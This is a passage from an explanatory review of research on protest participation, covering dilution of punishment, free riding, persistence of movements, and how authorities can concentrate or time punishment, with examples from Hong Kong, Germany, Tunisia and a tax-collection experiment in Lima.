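The remaining possibility is that students marched to show their friends how committed they were. Joining a small march is a stronger sign of commitment than joining a huge one. Students who marched after learning to expect fewer people did have more strongly antiauthoritarian friends than marchers who had not heard the figure, but this compares 18 marchers with 11. In a survey about the 2017 march, 27 of 59 participants said being politically active was an important part of their identity, and 28 said they had believed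 the march would bring political change.

Cantoni and colleagues expect these motives to be strongest in long-running movements whose governments tolerate some protest. Free riding should matter less in a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or end in defeat. Where protest is plainly illegal, as in the Soviet Union or North Korea, they argue that a crackdown is almost certain whatever the size of the crowd, but that a larger crowd reduces the share of protesters who suffer in it. They therefore expect strategic complements where people have most to fear, meaning that each person becomes more willing to protest as more others do.

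### Climate strikes in four German cities

*Free-Riding for Future* (Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert, 2021) used almost the same design to study the climate strike of September 20, 2019. Teenagers had led the earlier strikes, but the organizers explicitly invited adults to this one. The researchers surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne before and after the strike. They told a random two-thirds of them what share of respondents in their city planned to go or were leaning toward going, which was 32.5% in Berlin and almost 37% in the other three cities.

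This information raised expected turnout by 4.2 points among people who had guessed too low and reduced it by 5.5 points among people who had guessed too high. The researchers estimate that a one-point rise in expected turnout lowered a person's chance of taking part by 0.67 points, a slightly larger drop than in Hong Kong. About 166 people in the sample took part, more than four times as many as in the Hong Kong study, so the finding depends less on a few people.

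In the raw data the pattern was reversed, and people who expected a higher turnout were slightly more likely to take part, perhaps because enthusiasts tend to assume that others share their enthusiasm. An ordinary survey could therefore have made the strike look like a case of strategic complements. The experimental estimate avoids this problem by using only the changes in belief that the information caused.

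However, it depends on the assumption that the information affected participation only through expected turnout. Respondents also received no payment for accurate predictions, and Canen and Chakraborty point out that without it, people have no clear reason to report an average rather than the figure they think most likely, or any other they consider plausible. The 0.67 estimate may therefore be less precise than it looks, even with a larger sample.

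Jarke-Neuert and colleagues also discuss evidence from elsewhere that people are more likely to join when others do. Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei found that mobile phone coverage in Africa between 1998 and 2012 increased protest during economic downturns, a pattern consistent with people responding to their neighbors' participation. Felipe González found that Chilean students were more likely to skip school on national protest days in 2011 if others in their social networks did.

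These studies cover many more protests than the experiments do, but they don't isolate the effect of expected turnout. Cantoni and colleagues note that people can also use phones to learn where to meet or how badly the economy is doing. A classmate who goes to a protest may also bring a friend who cares little about total turnout.

The findings may be compatible, because someone could be more willing to march with five friends but less willing if another five thousand strangers are going. McAdam's evidence from Freedom Summer concerned friends, while the experiments in Hong Kong and the four German cities mostly concerned strangers. The Hong Kong researchers think their figure probably didn't change what students expected of their close friends, whose plans the students would already have known.

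### Rival rallies in Berlin and Erfurt

People on opposite sides of a confrontation can also react differently. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022), in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, studied rallies by Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party, and the left-wing counterprotests against them. The rallies took place in Berlin in May 2018 and in the smaller city of Erfurt a year later.

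The researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit likely protesters on each side. They had collected high and low expert forecasts of turnout, and chose at random which one each person saw for their own side and which for the opposing side. In Berlin, the low forecast was 5,000 and the high one was 10,000. People who saw the high forecast expected more protesters, on average, than those who saw the low one, so the researchers didn't need to divide people by their initial guesses.

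| Effect, in standard deviations | AfD supporters | Counterprotesters |
|---|---|---|
| High forecast for own side, on intention to go | −0.15 | +0.17 |
| High forecast for opposing side, on intention to go | +0.04 (not significant) | +0.08 (not significant) |
| High forecast for own side, on sending a photo from the Berlin event | −0.09 (not significant) | +0.19 (p < 0.10) |

A high forecast of their own side's turnout had a moderately large effect on people's intentions. It made AfD supporters about six percentage points less likely to say they would go and counterprotesters about six points more likely. The evidence about behavior is much weaker. Hager and colleagues asked people to send a photograph of themselves at the event, but few did in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt.

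The researchers suggest that the left had stronger social reasons to turn out. Counterprotesters had attended more protests than AfD supporters, an average of 6.1 compared with 4.8. They also tended to know more people who protested and were more likely to think of protests as fun. In Berlin, nightclubs organized a procession with electronic music, while the AfD offered speeches. The researchers had not specified these explanations in advance, and the two sides differed in many other ways, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

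The two groups also differed in popularity. In a national survey, 54% of people said they would scorn the AfD's Berlin protesters and 20% would praise them, while 24% would scorn the counterprotesters and 43% would praise them. A large turnout put off only the AfD's protesters, though one might expect the less popular group to value company more. Hager and colleagues suggest that a bigger rally attracts more attention, and therefore more disapproval if its cause is unpopular. A larger group also does little to reduce the scorn each member faces, as in the villages of Kyrgyzstan.

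### Little to fear from the state

None of these protests exposed ordinary participants to much official retaliation. The German events were legal and public. The Hong Kong march carried more risk, since police had used tear gas and batons against protesters in 2014. On the morning of the march, a bookseller whom mainland authorities had detained withdrew from leading it because he feared for his safety. But the authorities largely tolerated the annual marches, this one remained peaceful, and no arrests followed in the next two weeks.

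Dilution makes little difference when the penalty is small. In the letter example, doubling the list from twenty signatures to forty reduces each signer's expected loss by 12.5 if the penalty is 50, but by only 0.25 if the penalty is 1. A slight wish to leave the work to others could easily outweigh the smaller benefit. The experiments therefore show that people aren't always more willing to protest when they expect others to, but they are a poor test of whether people who might go to prison feel safer in a larger group.

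In *The Psychology of State Repression* (2019), the political scientist Lauren Young reported an experiment with 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe. Some, chosen at random, did an exercise that made them mildly afraid, while the others did a neutral one. The frightened participants were less willing to dissent, both in hypothetical situations and on a measure of actual behavior. They were also less willing to take risks, and more pessimistic about repression and about how many others would join in.

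In the models so far, the authority's strength and the expected number of participants are separate quantities. Young's result suggests that fear can change people's beliefs about both at once. Suppose a colleague values signing at 10 and expects sixty signatures, which makes the expected loss 8.3. If a frightening email from the employer lowers that expectation to forty-five, the expected loss rises to 11.1 and the colleague won't sign, even though the employer hasn't gained any capacity to punish or increased the penalty. If everyone gets the same email, the lower expectation may well come true.

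Young's experiment leaves open whether people join because they expect others to. It changed people's fear and measured what they expected others to do, whereas the Hong Kong experiment changed what students expected others to do and measured whether they marched. Frightened Zimbabweans may have held back because they expected fewer people to join them, because they expected more repression, or because fear itself made them cautious. The 2024 list experiments in China have a similar limit, since they estimated how much fear of repression deters people from protesting but did not test whether expecting a larger crowd would reassure them.

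A direct test would repeat the Hong Kong experiment in a place where marching is a crime, but it would be difficult to run safely. Participants would have to record their plans beforehand and later admit to having marched, and they could go to prison if the records leaked. Telling them that many others planned to go might also encourage them to take a serious risk. Measuring intentions anonymously would be safer, but intentions are a poor substitute for behavior. In Hong Kong, 17% of students planned or leaned toward marching, and 3% marched.

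### The chance of being decisive

Shadmehr offers a way to reconcile the experiments with theories of revolution. In his model, everyone benefits from a successful protest, whether or not they took part. People therefore join only because they might be decisive, which happens when the others are exactly one person short of the number needed.

If there are N other people, each of whom joins with probability p, and success requires one more than a share q of them, the chance of being decisive is

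(number of ways to choose qN people out of N) × p^(qN) × (1 − p)^((1 − q)N).

This chance is highest when p equals q. The table shows the chance of being decisive in a group of eleven people, each unsure what the other ten will do, when a modest goal needs four participants and when an ambitious goal needs eight.

| Chance that each other person joins | Goal needs four people | Goal needs eight people |
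|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 26.7% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| 70% | 0.9% | 26.7% |
| 90% | under 0.1% | 5.7% |

If people raise their estimate of how likely others are to join from 30% to 50%, each person is less likely to be needed for the modest goal and more likely to be needed for the ambitious one. The change therefore discourages people from joining the first protest, where participation decisions are strategic substitutes, and encourages them to join the second, where they are strategic complements. Shadmehr suggests that Hong Kong's march had a modest goal, such as keeping the movement alive, while the Iranian protests before the 1979 revolution had to bring down a strong regime.

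In a large country, each person has only a tiny chance of being decisive. Shadmehr's model allows for participation despite Tullock's paradox by assuming that people also care about what success would mean for others. Suppose a new government is worth 1,000 to each person, and everyone values each fellow citizen's gain at half a percent of their own, or 5. With N other citizens, success is worth 1,000 + 5N to each person. In the simplest version of the model, someone undecided about joining has a 1 in N + 1 chance of being decisive. As N grows, the expected benefit of joining approaches 5, so people will still join if their personal loss from joining is below about 5.

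The theory fits the Hong Kong result, but Shadmehr designed it partly to explain that result, so the fit is weak evidence for it. The German rallies are a more independent test, though a rough one. Hager and colleagues think that the AfD's supporters wanted political change, while the counterprotesters mainly wanted to defend existing democratic values. If the AfD's goal was the harder one, a larger expected turnout should have encouraged its supporters more than the counterprotesters. Instead, it discouraged the AfD's supporters and encouraged the counterprotesters. However, neither side was trying to overthrow a regime, and enjoyment or public approval could have mattered more to participants than the chance of being decisive.

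The model also implies that if the costs of protesting follow a bell curve around an average that nobody knows exactly, actions are complements only when success requires more than half of the group. The crowd in Leipzig on the decisive night in October 1989 was equal to less than a seventh of the city's population, so if the group includes every resident, that revolution falls well within the range where the model predicts free riding. A threshold of one-half is more plausible if the group includes only people who might seriously have considered marching, but researchers would have to define that group before the protest to avoid choosing whichever definition fits.

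Shadmehr's model also implies that making a regime harder to overthrow can make its fall more likely. In one numerical example, this happens when the share of citizens needed rises from 60% to 80%. People who thought a weak regime would fall without them may think their help is needed against a stronger one, and the extra participation can outweigh the higher requirement. In the standard global game, a stronger regime always discourages participation.

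Shadmehr's model produces strategic complements but not safety in numbers. As in the standard global game, a larger crowd doesn't dilute punishment, and others' participation matters only by changing a person's chance of being decisive. That can help explain why people join a growing revolt, but not why they stay once nearly everyone has joined. With the ambitious goal in the table, the chance of being decisive falls from 26.7% to 5.7% as the others' chance of joining rises from 70% to 90%. It would be zero if all ten others were certain to join. If a larger crowd did dilute punishment, people would have a reason to stay even when no single person was needed for success.

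The threshold account therefore holds only when the threat is large enough for the protection of numbers to outweigh free riding. In the letter example, suppose that signing feels less necessary on a longer list, so that its value falls from 10 with fifty signatures to 8 with a hundred. If the penalty is 50, the expected loss falls from 10 to 5, and the net gain from signing rises from 0 to 3. If the penalty is only 5, the expected loss falls from 1 to 0.5, and the net gain falls from 9 to 7.5. A longer list would make the same colleagues more willing to sign under the harsh employer but less willing under the mild one.

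## Whether large movements keep going: evidence and models, 2021 to 2025

Most street movements shrink within weeks. If a harsh threat makes people want company, large crowds should instead stay large, since anyone who leaves gives up a fairly safe chance to speak. Yet movements can shrink even where marching is very safe. In an early version of *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) counted 19 arrests among about 1.35 million participants in Hong Kong's July 1 marches between 2003 and 2018, or one for every 71,000 people. Turnout still varied from more than 500,000 to fewer than 20,000, and fear of arrest on the day can't explain much of that variation.

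### How protests rise and fall

Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Protests*, looked for movements among about 1.2 million protest events in 218 countries from 1980 to 2020. Software had extracted the events from news reports. They counted a run of protests as a durable movement if it lasted at least ten days, with no more than one day off, and if the country had more than twice its average number of protests throughout, in at least twice the average number of places.

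About 96% of the events were one-off protests. The rest included 6,014 durable movements. Half of these lasted 15 days or less, and 90% lasted 22 days or less. When the researchers shuffled the dates at random, they found only about 42 movements on average, none longer than 15 days. So protests persist more than chance would predict, though one reason may be that the same grievance brings people out day after day.

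The table shows how many cities had protests, as a share of the number on the movement's biggest day.

| Day | Cities protesting, relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| 10 days before | 15–20% |
| 5 days before | nearly 30% |
| 1 day before | 44% |
| Peak | 100% |
| 1 day after | 51% |
| 5 days after | 40% |
| 10 days after | 30% |
| 20 days after | about 20% |

Under a threshold model with a high stable equilibrium, we would expect a plateau at the top, but the figures show a spike. Some of that spike comes from aligning the movements by their biggest day, which would be higher than the days around it even if a movement's size merely fluctuated. After the first day, the decline is slower than the rise was. The figures also count cities, not people, so a movement that retreated to a huge crowd in the capital would appear to have collapsed.

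The definition also misses some long movements. Leipzig's weekly marches would not have qualified by themselves. The longest movement the researchers mention, in Serbia in 1996 and 1997, lasted 41 days by their measure, whereas Hong Kong's Umbrella Revolution of 2014 went on for months. *Corruption, Overreach, and Hardship* (Lee and Carothers, 2025) reported almost daily protests in Serbia and Georgia since late 2024, and the European Democracy Hub reports that some of 2025's movements continued into 2026. Long movements are therefore possible but unusual.

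Movements ended sooner in autocracies and weak democracies, where 33% lasted beyond the shortest category of 10 to 15 days, compared with 48% in mature democracies. The share of cities still protesting in the week after the peak was also about five percentage points lower. Cantoni and colleagues consider this consistent with crackdowns. However, protests in autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to belong to a movement (5.1%, compared with 3.4% in mature democracies). This roughly fits the idea that people under a repressive government protest together or not at all, but it could also be because small protests there are less likely to reach the news.

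Some movements end because they have won. In Egypt in 2011, protests spread on January 25 and remained widespread until President Mubarak resigned on February 11. A decline after success is not evidence against self-sustaining participation, and the averages mix such cases with defeats. The researchers say much less is known about why protests end than about how they start.

### Marching again a year later

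A movement can also last because taking part once makes people more likely to take part again. This is hard to establish from ordinary records, because committed people will turn up every year anyway. In the published version of *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by offering some Hong Kong students HK$350 (about US$45) each to spend five minutes at the 2017 march collecting information on the size of the crowd. The offer gave them a reason to attend that was unrelated to their politics.

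A second group could earn the same amount by measuring crowds in subway stations a week later, and a third got no offer. The subway group was no more likely to march than the group with no offer, so the money by itself made little difference. Among the 849 students with complete data, the march offer raised attendance in 2017 by about 10.6 percentage points, from a base of 1.2%.

No students received an offer for the 2018 march, but those who had received one in 2017 were 5.0 percentage points more likely to attend, compared with a base of 2.5%. Dividing this effect by the offer's effect on attendance in 2017 implies that going to the 2017 march because of the offer raised a student's chance of going in 2018 by about 47 percentage points.

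The researchers also varied the share of students who got the march offer across 98 groups, most of them made up of students in the same year and subject. In some groups they aimed to make the offer to half or three-quarters of the participants, and in others to 1%, which in practice meant one person or nobody.

| Share of the group with the march offer | Effect of the offer on marching in 2017 | Effect on marching in 2018 |
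|---|---|---|
| 1% | +13.3 points | −3.3 points |
| 50% | +10.5 points | +2.9 points |
| 75% | +10.5 points | +8.4 points |

In 2017 the offer worked about equally well however many classmates had also received it, although the estimate for the 1% groups is very imprecise because few students in them had an offer. By 2018 only students from the groups with many offers were still marching at a higher rate. Something that happened at or after the first march, and that depended on classmates, seems to have kept them involved.

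Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that new or closer friendships explain why students with an offer in 2017 marched in 2018. If old friends had been responsible, classmates without an offer should have come too in 2018, and they didn't. Students with an offer in the 50% and 75% groups also reported more new or closer friendships with politically active people than those in the 1% groups. Among students in the 75% groups who had an offer in 2017 and planned to march in 2018, over 40% went, by far the highest rate. Friends may have told them where to meet, or made it embarrassing to stay home.

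The evidence on friendship is weaker than the evidence on attendance, though. The estimated increase in friendships was 3.7 points in the 50% groups but 2.2 points in the 75% groups, where the lasting effect on marching was larger. The survey also asked about friendships after the 2018 march, so some of them may have resulted from marching again.

Changed beliefs explain the results less well. A year later, the offer had almost no average effect on students' political beliefs or on what they thought other people believed. In the 75% groups, the estimated change in beliefs about others was slightly in the wrong direction for this explanation. But these estimates are noisy, and the researchers do not rule out some role for beliefs.

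A persistence rate of 47% is high for the effect of a five-minute task a year earlier, but it is not enough to keep a movement at full size. If the rate stayed the same, a thousand extra marchers would fall to about 470 after one year, 220 after two and 100 after three. The movement would have to recruit replacements, and the students in the experiment did not noticeably bring in classmates who had received no offer.

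A study of the American Tea Party movement by Andreas Madestam and colleagues had a similar result. According to Cantoni and colleagues, it used differences in the weather to isolate the effect of the first protest's size, and found that a 1% larger first protest led to later protests in the same county that were 0.79% larger, so an early advantage lasted but did not grow. Participants in both studies faced little danger, so neither shows whether a shared risk would bind people together more tightly or frighten them off after one march.

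### A government that waits

Protesters give up time and wages even when they face no danger. Correa (2025), in *Persistent Protests*, models a contest between citizens who can join or leave at any time and a government that can give in or wait for them to tire. The protest harms the government more as the crowd grows and as the protest goes on. Everyone benefits if the government gives in, but those still protesting then also get a "veteran reward", the satisfaction of having helped to win. This reward is larger for people who have protested longer.

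In every equilibrium in which a protest occurs, protesters grow in number while the government ignores them. When their number peaks, the government may give in. If it doesn't, people start to leave, and the government might then give in at any time.

The crowd has to shrink because each protester costs the government more as the protest goes on. Suppose that giving in would cost the government 3,000 a day, and that every thousand protesters cost it 30 a day on day 20 but 60 a day on day 50, as lost business and damage to its reputation mount up. The government is then indifferent between giving in and waiting when it faces 100,000 people on day 20, or 50,000 on day 50. If more people than that were still protesting, it would give in at once.

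Correa's 2022 draft gives the rule for leaving. A protester goes home when

θ ≥ λ × v,

where θ is what another day of protest costs that person, λ is the chance that the government gives in that day, and v is the veteran reward they have built up. If the chance is 5% and the reward is 100, staying is worth 5, so someone whose day costs 4 stays. Later the chance may have fallen to 3% while the reward has risen to 120. Staying is now worth only 3.6, and the same person leaves. People whose time is cheapest join first and leave last.

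In the model, the government always gives in eventually if a protest takes place, but never before turnout peaks. Falling turnout is therefore a poor measure of failure.

Correa's model doesn't fit every protest. In the model, even partial concessions begin only when a protest peaks, but East Germany's leader lost his post in October 1989, while the Leipzig marches were still growing. The model also allows only one peak per protest, whereas Lee and Carothers describe protests in Türkiye and Israel that flared up again whenever the government did something new. But the theory is about leaderless protests that demand a policy change in a democracy, and its basic version doesn't include repression.

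The model also has no dilution of punishment. A person gives up as much by protesting for a day in a large crowd as in a small one, and others' participation helps only by making the government give in sooner. There is always another equilibrium in which nobody protests and the government never gives in, so a protest may fail to start. But the largest crowd the model can produce lasts only an instant, because anyone whose time is valuable enough to have joined late will soon have reason to leave.

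### Friendships made during an uprising

Besides changing how many people return, new friendships can produce *hysteresis*, where a movement can survive conditions under which it could not have begun. The letter to the employer has this property because of dilution. A list that would survive a penalty of 62 could not form by itself until the penalty fell below 22.5. In *Modeling revolutions in networked societies*, Aguilar-Velázquez, Boyer and Boyer (2025) get a similar result from new social ties, using a model inspired by the Tunisian uprising that began in December 2010.

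The simulation has 100,000 discontented people with about ten contacts each. At each step, about one person rebels spontaneously. Each active rebel may prompt any of their contacts to rebel, then becomes inactive again to avoid detection. Another 20,000 people, the "oppressors", watch for rebels, and anyone they detect cannot rebel for several steps. The main parameter, σ, is the average number of people one rebel would prompt to rebel through the original contacts. It is low when people are too afraid to talk.

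Each outburst dies away if σ is below 1, but if σ is above 1, rebellion spreads until between 20% and 40% of the population is active at any time. Two active people who share an active contact may form a new tie, and these ties make the change at σ = 1 sudden instead of gradual.

The researchers then raised σ slowly from 0 to 2 and lowered it again. Rebellion continued even after σ had fallen well below 1. At a σ of 0.5, a rebel has a 5% chance of getting each contact to rebel. A rebel with ten contacts therefore recruits an average of 0.5 new rebels, which is too few to sustain the rebellion. With thirty contacts, the average rises to 1.5, so a population that has already made friends in the streets can go on rebelling at a level of fear that would have prevented the uprising from starting.

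The effect depends on people forming new ties that last. It was strong when new ties had a 10% chance of disappearing at each step, but absent when the chance was 50% or when people could not form new ties. The Hong Kong result is loosely similar, since the offer had a lasting effect only in groups where many students had received it.

The simulation may exaggerate how well rebels withstand a crackdown. Aguilar-Velázquez and colleagues interpret a fall in σ as harsher repression, but in their main setup σ also controls the oppressors' chance of detecting a rebel. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 therefore frightens people but also halves the chance that any given oppressor detects them, which may explain some of the rebellion's resilience.

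They use hysteresis to explain why governments became more repressive after the Arab uprisings. In their account, ending the unrest took more force than preventing it once had. Because they built the model to explain this pattern, its success in doing so is weak evidence for the model. There is some independent evidence that protest in Tunisia stayed above its earlier level. In the data that Cantoni and colleagues use, protests made up 9 of every 1,000 recorded events in Tunisia from 1980 to 2010, 89 during the revolution, and 29 from 2011 to 2020. Lasting ties could be the reason, but so could the fall of a government that had punished protest.

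### Signing once and marching every week

People in these movements had to decide again each time whether to march, while someone who has signed a published letter usually can't withdraw their name. In the earlier calculations, the letter went out for new signatures every month, which made it somewhat like a march. If it is instead published once and keeps every name, the number of signers can't fall, even if signers change their minds.

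Permanence makes the letter easier to start in one respect. Everyone on a permanent list is a committed signer, so 21 names at once are enough, instead of more than 28, when values run evenly from 0 to 25. With only 15 names, the list would neither grow nor shrink, and those 15 signers, unable to withdraw, would face a two-in-three chance of punishment.

Signers of a permanent list would also remain exposed. An employer that can punish ten new people a year will have punished half of a hundred signers after five years. Each signer should then expect to lose 25 instead of 5, which is more than signing was worth in the original example. A marcher who foresaw this could stop marching, although photographs may make even a single march hard to take back. Numbers protect the signers of a permanent list only if the employer can punish just a small share of them over the whole time it might retaliate.

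Participation in a letter, measured by the number of signatures, sustains itself almost by definition, so it is weak evidence of the signers' resolve. Whether they would sign a second letter would be a better test. The letter may also put less pressure on the employer over time, because it doesn't do new damage every day as the protesters in Correa's model do.

For marches, the claim holds only while people value another march more than the time it takes and the remaining risk. Suppose the hundred colleagues march every week, with the same values and penalties as in the letter, and expect each week's turnout to match the last. If marching stays as valuable to them, 72 can keep marching indefinitely. If it becomes worth 2% less to everyone each week, turnout falls only from 72 to 61 in the first ten weeks. But everyone who leaves raises the risk for the rest, so turnout then falls faster,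 to 31 by the seventeenth week and zero by the nineteenth.

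## When and whom to punish: models of the authority's choice, 2009 to 2026

In all these calculations, the employer punishes ten people at random whenever a list appears, whether the list has fifteen names or ninety. Real authorities can choose whom to punish and when, and either choice can make a small capacity to punish much more effective.

### Punishing in an announced order

If the employer punishes signers at random, it can rule out a full list only if it can punish more than twenty of the hundred colleagues. Suppose instead that it can punish only one person, and announces beforehand that it will punish the signer whose name comes first alphabetically. Signing is still worth 10, being punished is still a loss of 50, and everyone decides at the same time.

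1. Adams comes first in the alphabet. If she signs, the employer will punish her whatever anyone else does, and she will lose 40 on balance. She doesn't sign.
2. Baker comes second and would be safe if Adams signed. But he can work out that she won't, so the employer would punish him. He doesn't sign either.
3. Clark can work out that neither Adams nor Baker will sign, which leaves her first in line. The same reasoning continues down to the hundredth colleague.

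Nobody signs, and the employer punishes nobody. If the employer had picked its one target at random, a full list would have been well worth signing. The announced order puts all the risk on Adams. Once she drops out, the risk falls on Baker, who drops out too, and so on until nobody is left, however long the list. Collecting pledges in secret wouldn't help, since Adams would lose 40 however many others signed.

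The order of punishment can also follow the order in which people act. Jehiel and Leduc consider an authority that commits itself to punishing whoever speaks out first. On social media, time stamps make it easy to tell who that was. No one wants to be first, so no one speaks. The threat works even if the authority is slow to respond, as long as people care enough about what happens to them later.

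If the authority can single out individuals but can't commit to a punishment rule, silence is still an equilibrium, but not the only one. For example, if people would speak out without the threat and everyone expects the authority to punish only the fifth person to speak, four people speak and the rest keep quiet.

### How the chain can break

The argument assumes that colleagues know the order, believe the employer will stick to it, and would all rather stay silent than face certain punishment. If Adams turned out to be its best engineer, the employer would be tempted to punish Baker instead. The lawyers for the fired EPA employees say the agency singled out staff on probation, but a preference like that works as an order only if people can predict it.

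Each colleague also has to trust everyone further up the list to reason correctly. Suppose each has a 3% chance of signing by mistake, about the rate in Macy and Evtushenko's simulations. The colleague in 54th place then has an 80% chance that somebody ahead will sign by mistake and be punished. That lowers the expected loss to just under 10, so this colleague signs, and so do the forty-six further down. The employer could deter all of them again if it could punish three people. The hundredth colleague would then be safe only if three others signed by mistake, and would expect to lose about 21.

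Someone who signs on principle, knowing they will be punished, uses up the authority's capacity in the same way. Jehiel and Leduc show that an authority that can't tell such fearless people from the rest has to punish them one after another, and can deter the others only if its capacity exceeds the number of fearless people. If it can identify them, it does better to leave them alone and save its threat for people who would respond to it. This leaves a few well-known dissidents in an otherwise silent population. Better information about who is fearless can therefore help the authority more than the capacity to punish more people.

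When the order is announced, colleagues also know exactly whom they need to protect. If the other ninety-nine promised Adams 41 between them, or about 0.41 each, she would come out slightly ahead by signing. Punishing her would use up the employer's capacity, so everyone else would be safe. This would require her to trust them to pay, and all of them to be sure that the employer could not punish a second person.

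A rule that the employer must treat all signers alike would also defeat the order, because the employer couldn't then single out Adams. In *Conventions, Morals and Strategy*, Basu (2021) argues more broadly for conventions, set in advance, that limit a leader's power. He uses two invented games, one called the Incarceration Game, to show how conventions and leaders can fail to produce justice.

### Concentrated enforcement

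Crime researchers came to the same idea because they wanted people to obey rules. Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer developed it in a 2009 paper, *The Dynamics of Deterrence*, and Kleiman explained it that year in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. He compared two classrooms. In a well-behaved one, the teacher can give her full attention to a boy who throws a spitball, while in an unruly one she is too busy breaking up a fight. The same teacher and children could end up in either situation.

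His main example has two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, breaking it carries a $15 penalty, and the authorities can punish only one violation at a time. If both break the rule, each has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so the expected loss is $7.50. That is cheaper than obeying, so both break the rule and the authorities punish one of them in every round.

Now the authorities announce that if both break the rule, they will punish Al. Al obeys. Bob is then the only possible offender and would certainly pay $15, so he obeys too. Violations fall from two per round to none, and punishments from one to none. The authorities could have achieved the same by doubling their capacity, but the announcement costs nothing.

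When an announcement alone isn't enough, Kleiman recommended "dynamic concentration", in which the authorities watch a small group of offenders closely until their behavior improves, then use the freed capacity to add more people to the group. He pointed to a probation program called HOPE and a drug crackdown in High Point as signs that this was feasible, though he admitted that "the trick is making it work in practice." Another program, Operation Ceasefire, publicly gave priority to homicides in the order they happened, so that no gang would want to be the first to kill.

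### Late taxpayers in Lima

Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, tested concentrated threats in Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima, Peru. The district could send thousands of legal writs a month to people who owed property taxes and local charges, but could take money from only about 400 bank accounts.

The problem has the same structure as the letter. Suppose a thousand people each owe 100, the district can collect by force from only a hundred of them, and it offers to let anyone settle for 80. If nobody settles, each person has a 10% chance of losing 100, so paying 80 makes no sense. If everyone else settles, a holdout is sure to lose 100. With random enforcement, nobody settling and everyone settling are therefore both equilibria. If the district instead publishes the order in which it will collect, the first hundred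 people settle because they are certain to be collected from, the next hundred settle because the first hundred have, and so on through ten rounds.

The researchers doubted that real taxpayers would reason through so many steps. *Using Divide and Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, an earlier companion paper by Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, limits the result to settings without "behavioral frictions". For the field test, the researchers therefore designed a scheme that requires much less foresight, because people who receive a threat only have to believe it. The district threatens a small group, waits for most of them to pay, and uses the freed capacity to threaten the next group.

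Between April and September 2021, the researchers randomly divided 13,432 people who had missed their first-quarter payment. The district treated the control group as usual. It told everyone at once that they were late, sent writs to most of them, waited about three months, and then garnished bank accounts, mainly those of people who owed the most.

For the other group, the researchers ranked people by how much the district could expect to collect from them relative to the enforcement capacity they were likely to use. Each week, the 400 highest-ranked people who had paid no more than half of what they owed received a firm deadline, on average six weeks away, after which the district would garnish their accounts. The next 400 heard that they had twelve weeks and might move into the top 400 at any time. The rest heard only that they might move into the next 400.

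The district carried out almost the same number of garnishments in each group, 533 with the new scheme and 531 without it. Over five months, the new scheme brought in 9.2% more tax, or 7.5% more after correcting for a few large payments. It also needed about a third as many notices and writs. The district later adopted a simpler version with two rounds of threats to 500 people. The researchers estimate that this version would raise revenue by 11.3%, though with about a hundred more garnishments than either group had in the experiment.

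Threatening only as many people as the district could punish turned out to be too cautious, because people take time to pay. In one of the researchers' examples, a city can collect by force from twenty people every ten days. If it threatens only twenty at a time, all of them pay, so a hundred people pay in fifty days. If it threatens fifty at a time and 60% pay, 150 people pay in the same time, and the city can still punish the twenty who refuse in each round.

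The experiment supports concentrated threats more than the chain of reasoning behind an announced order. The firm deadline made people considerably more likely to pay. But the second group, who could have foreseen that their turn was coming, responded only slightly, and people in the third group became slightly less likely to pay. Taxpayers seem to have reacted only once the threat reached them.

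A legal writ had about as large an effect as the firm deadline, even though the district rarely followed up on one. Kapon and colleagues infer from this that taxpayers may misjudge their risk, which is a problem for every model in which people respond to the dilution of punishment. An employer that sent a stern warning to all hundred colleagues might deter many of them, although it could punish only ten.

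Tax debtors are also probably easier to deter than dissidents, because they gain nothing from one another's defiance except a lower risk, and garnishing one person's account is unlikely to anger the rest. Jesús María normally collected most of what it was owed in the end, so the experiment didn't show that ordered threats can break up a mass refusal.

### An authority that can strike only once

Timing matters most for an authority that can't keep punishing people. Jehiel and Leduc assume that a government can crack down only once, because repeated crackdowns might make it unpopular enough to fall. They mention the Egyptian government's hesitation over Tahrir Square in 2011 and the Chinese leadership's initial restraint in 1989. In their model, people decide in turn whether to join, and everyone can see how many have joined. After each decision, the government can wait or arrest up to B participants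 at random.

It is a mistake for this government to arrest the first protester, because doing so uses up its only threat and everyone who comes later can join safely. As long as few people have joined, the possibility of arrest still deters others, so a patient government prefers to wait.

It can't wait forever, because each new participant dilutes the punishment. The *dissuasion threshold*, m, is the size at which punishment becomes too diluted to deter anyone. It is the whole number for which

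BC/m < b < BC/(m − 1),

where b is the net benefit, before any punishment, of belonging to a movement that everyone still to come will join. In the letter example, BC is 10 × 50 = 500. If b is 11, then m is 46, because 500/46 is 10.87 and 500/45 is 11.11. (A benefit of exactly 10 would make 500/50 an exact tie, which the definition excludes.)

Suppose there is no limit to the number of people who might join, and 44 have done so. If a 45th joined and the government still held back, the 46th would face an expected loss of at most 10.87, less than joining is worth. That person would join, and so would everyone after. The government would have nothing to gain by waiting, so it would strike as soon as the 45th person joined. The 45th person would then face a 10 in 45 chance of arrest, for an expected loss of 11.11, and so would stay out.

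The protest can never have more than m − 2 participants, in this case 44. The government can crack down only once, so it arrests none of them and keeps the threat that deters the 45th. The first people to join are therefore safe, whereas in the original letter the first signers were in the most danger. But the protest stops growing just before its size would protect it.

A small protest may still fail to form. If joining is worthwhile only in a movement of at least sixty people, the first person can foresee that the movement will stop growing at 44 people or fewer, so nobody joins. Jehiel and Leduc prove this for any movement whose minimum useful size is larger than m − 2.

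### How more capacity can allow a larger protest

The table shows the largest possible protest when joining is worth 11 and the penalty is 50.

| People the government can arrest, B | Dissuasion threshold, m | Largest possible protest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 23 | 21 |
| 10 | 46 | 44 |
| 20 | 91 | 89 |

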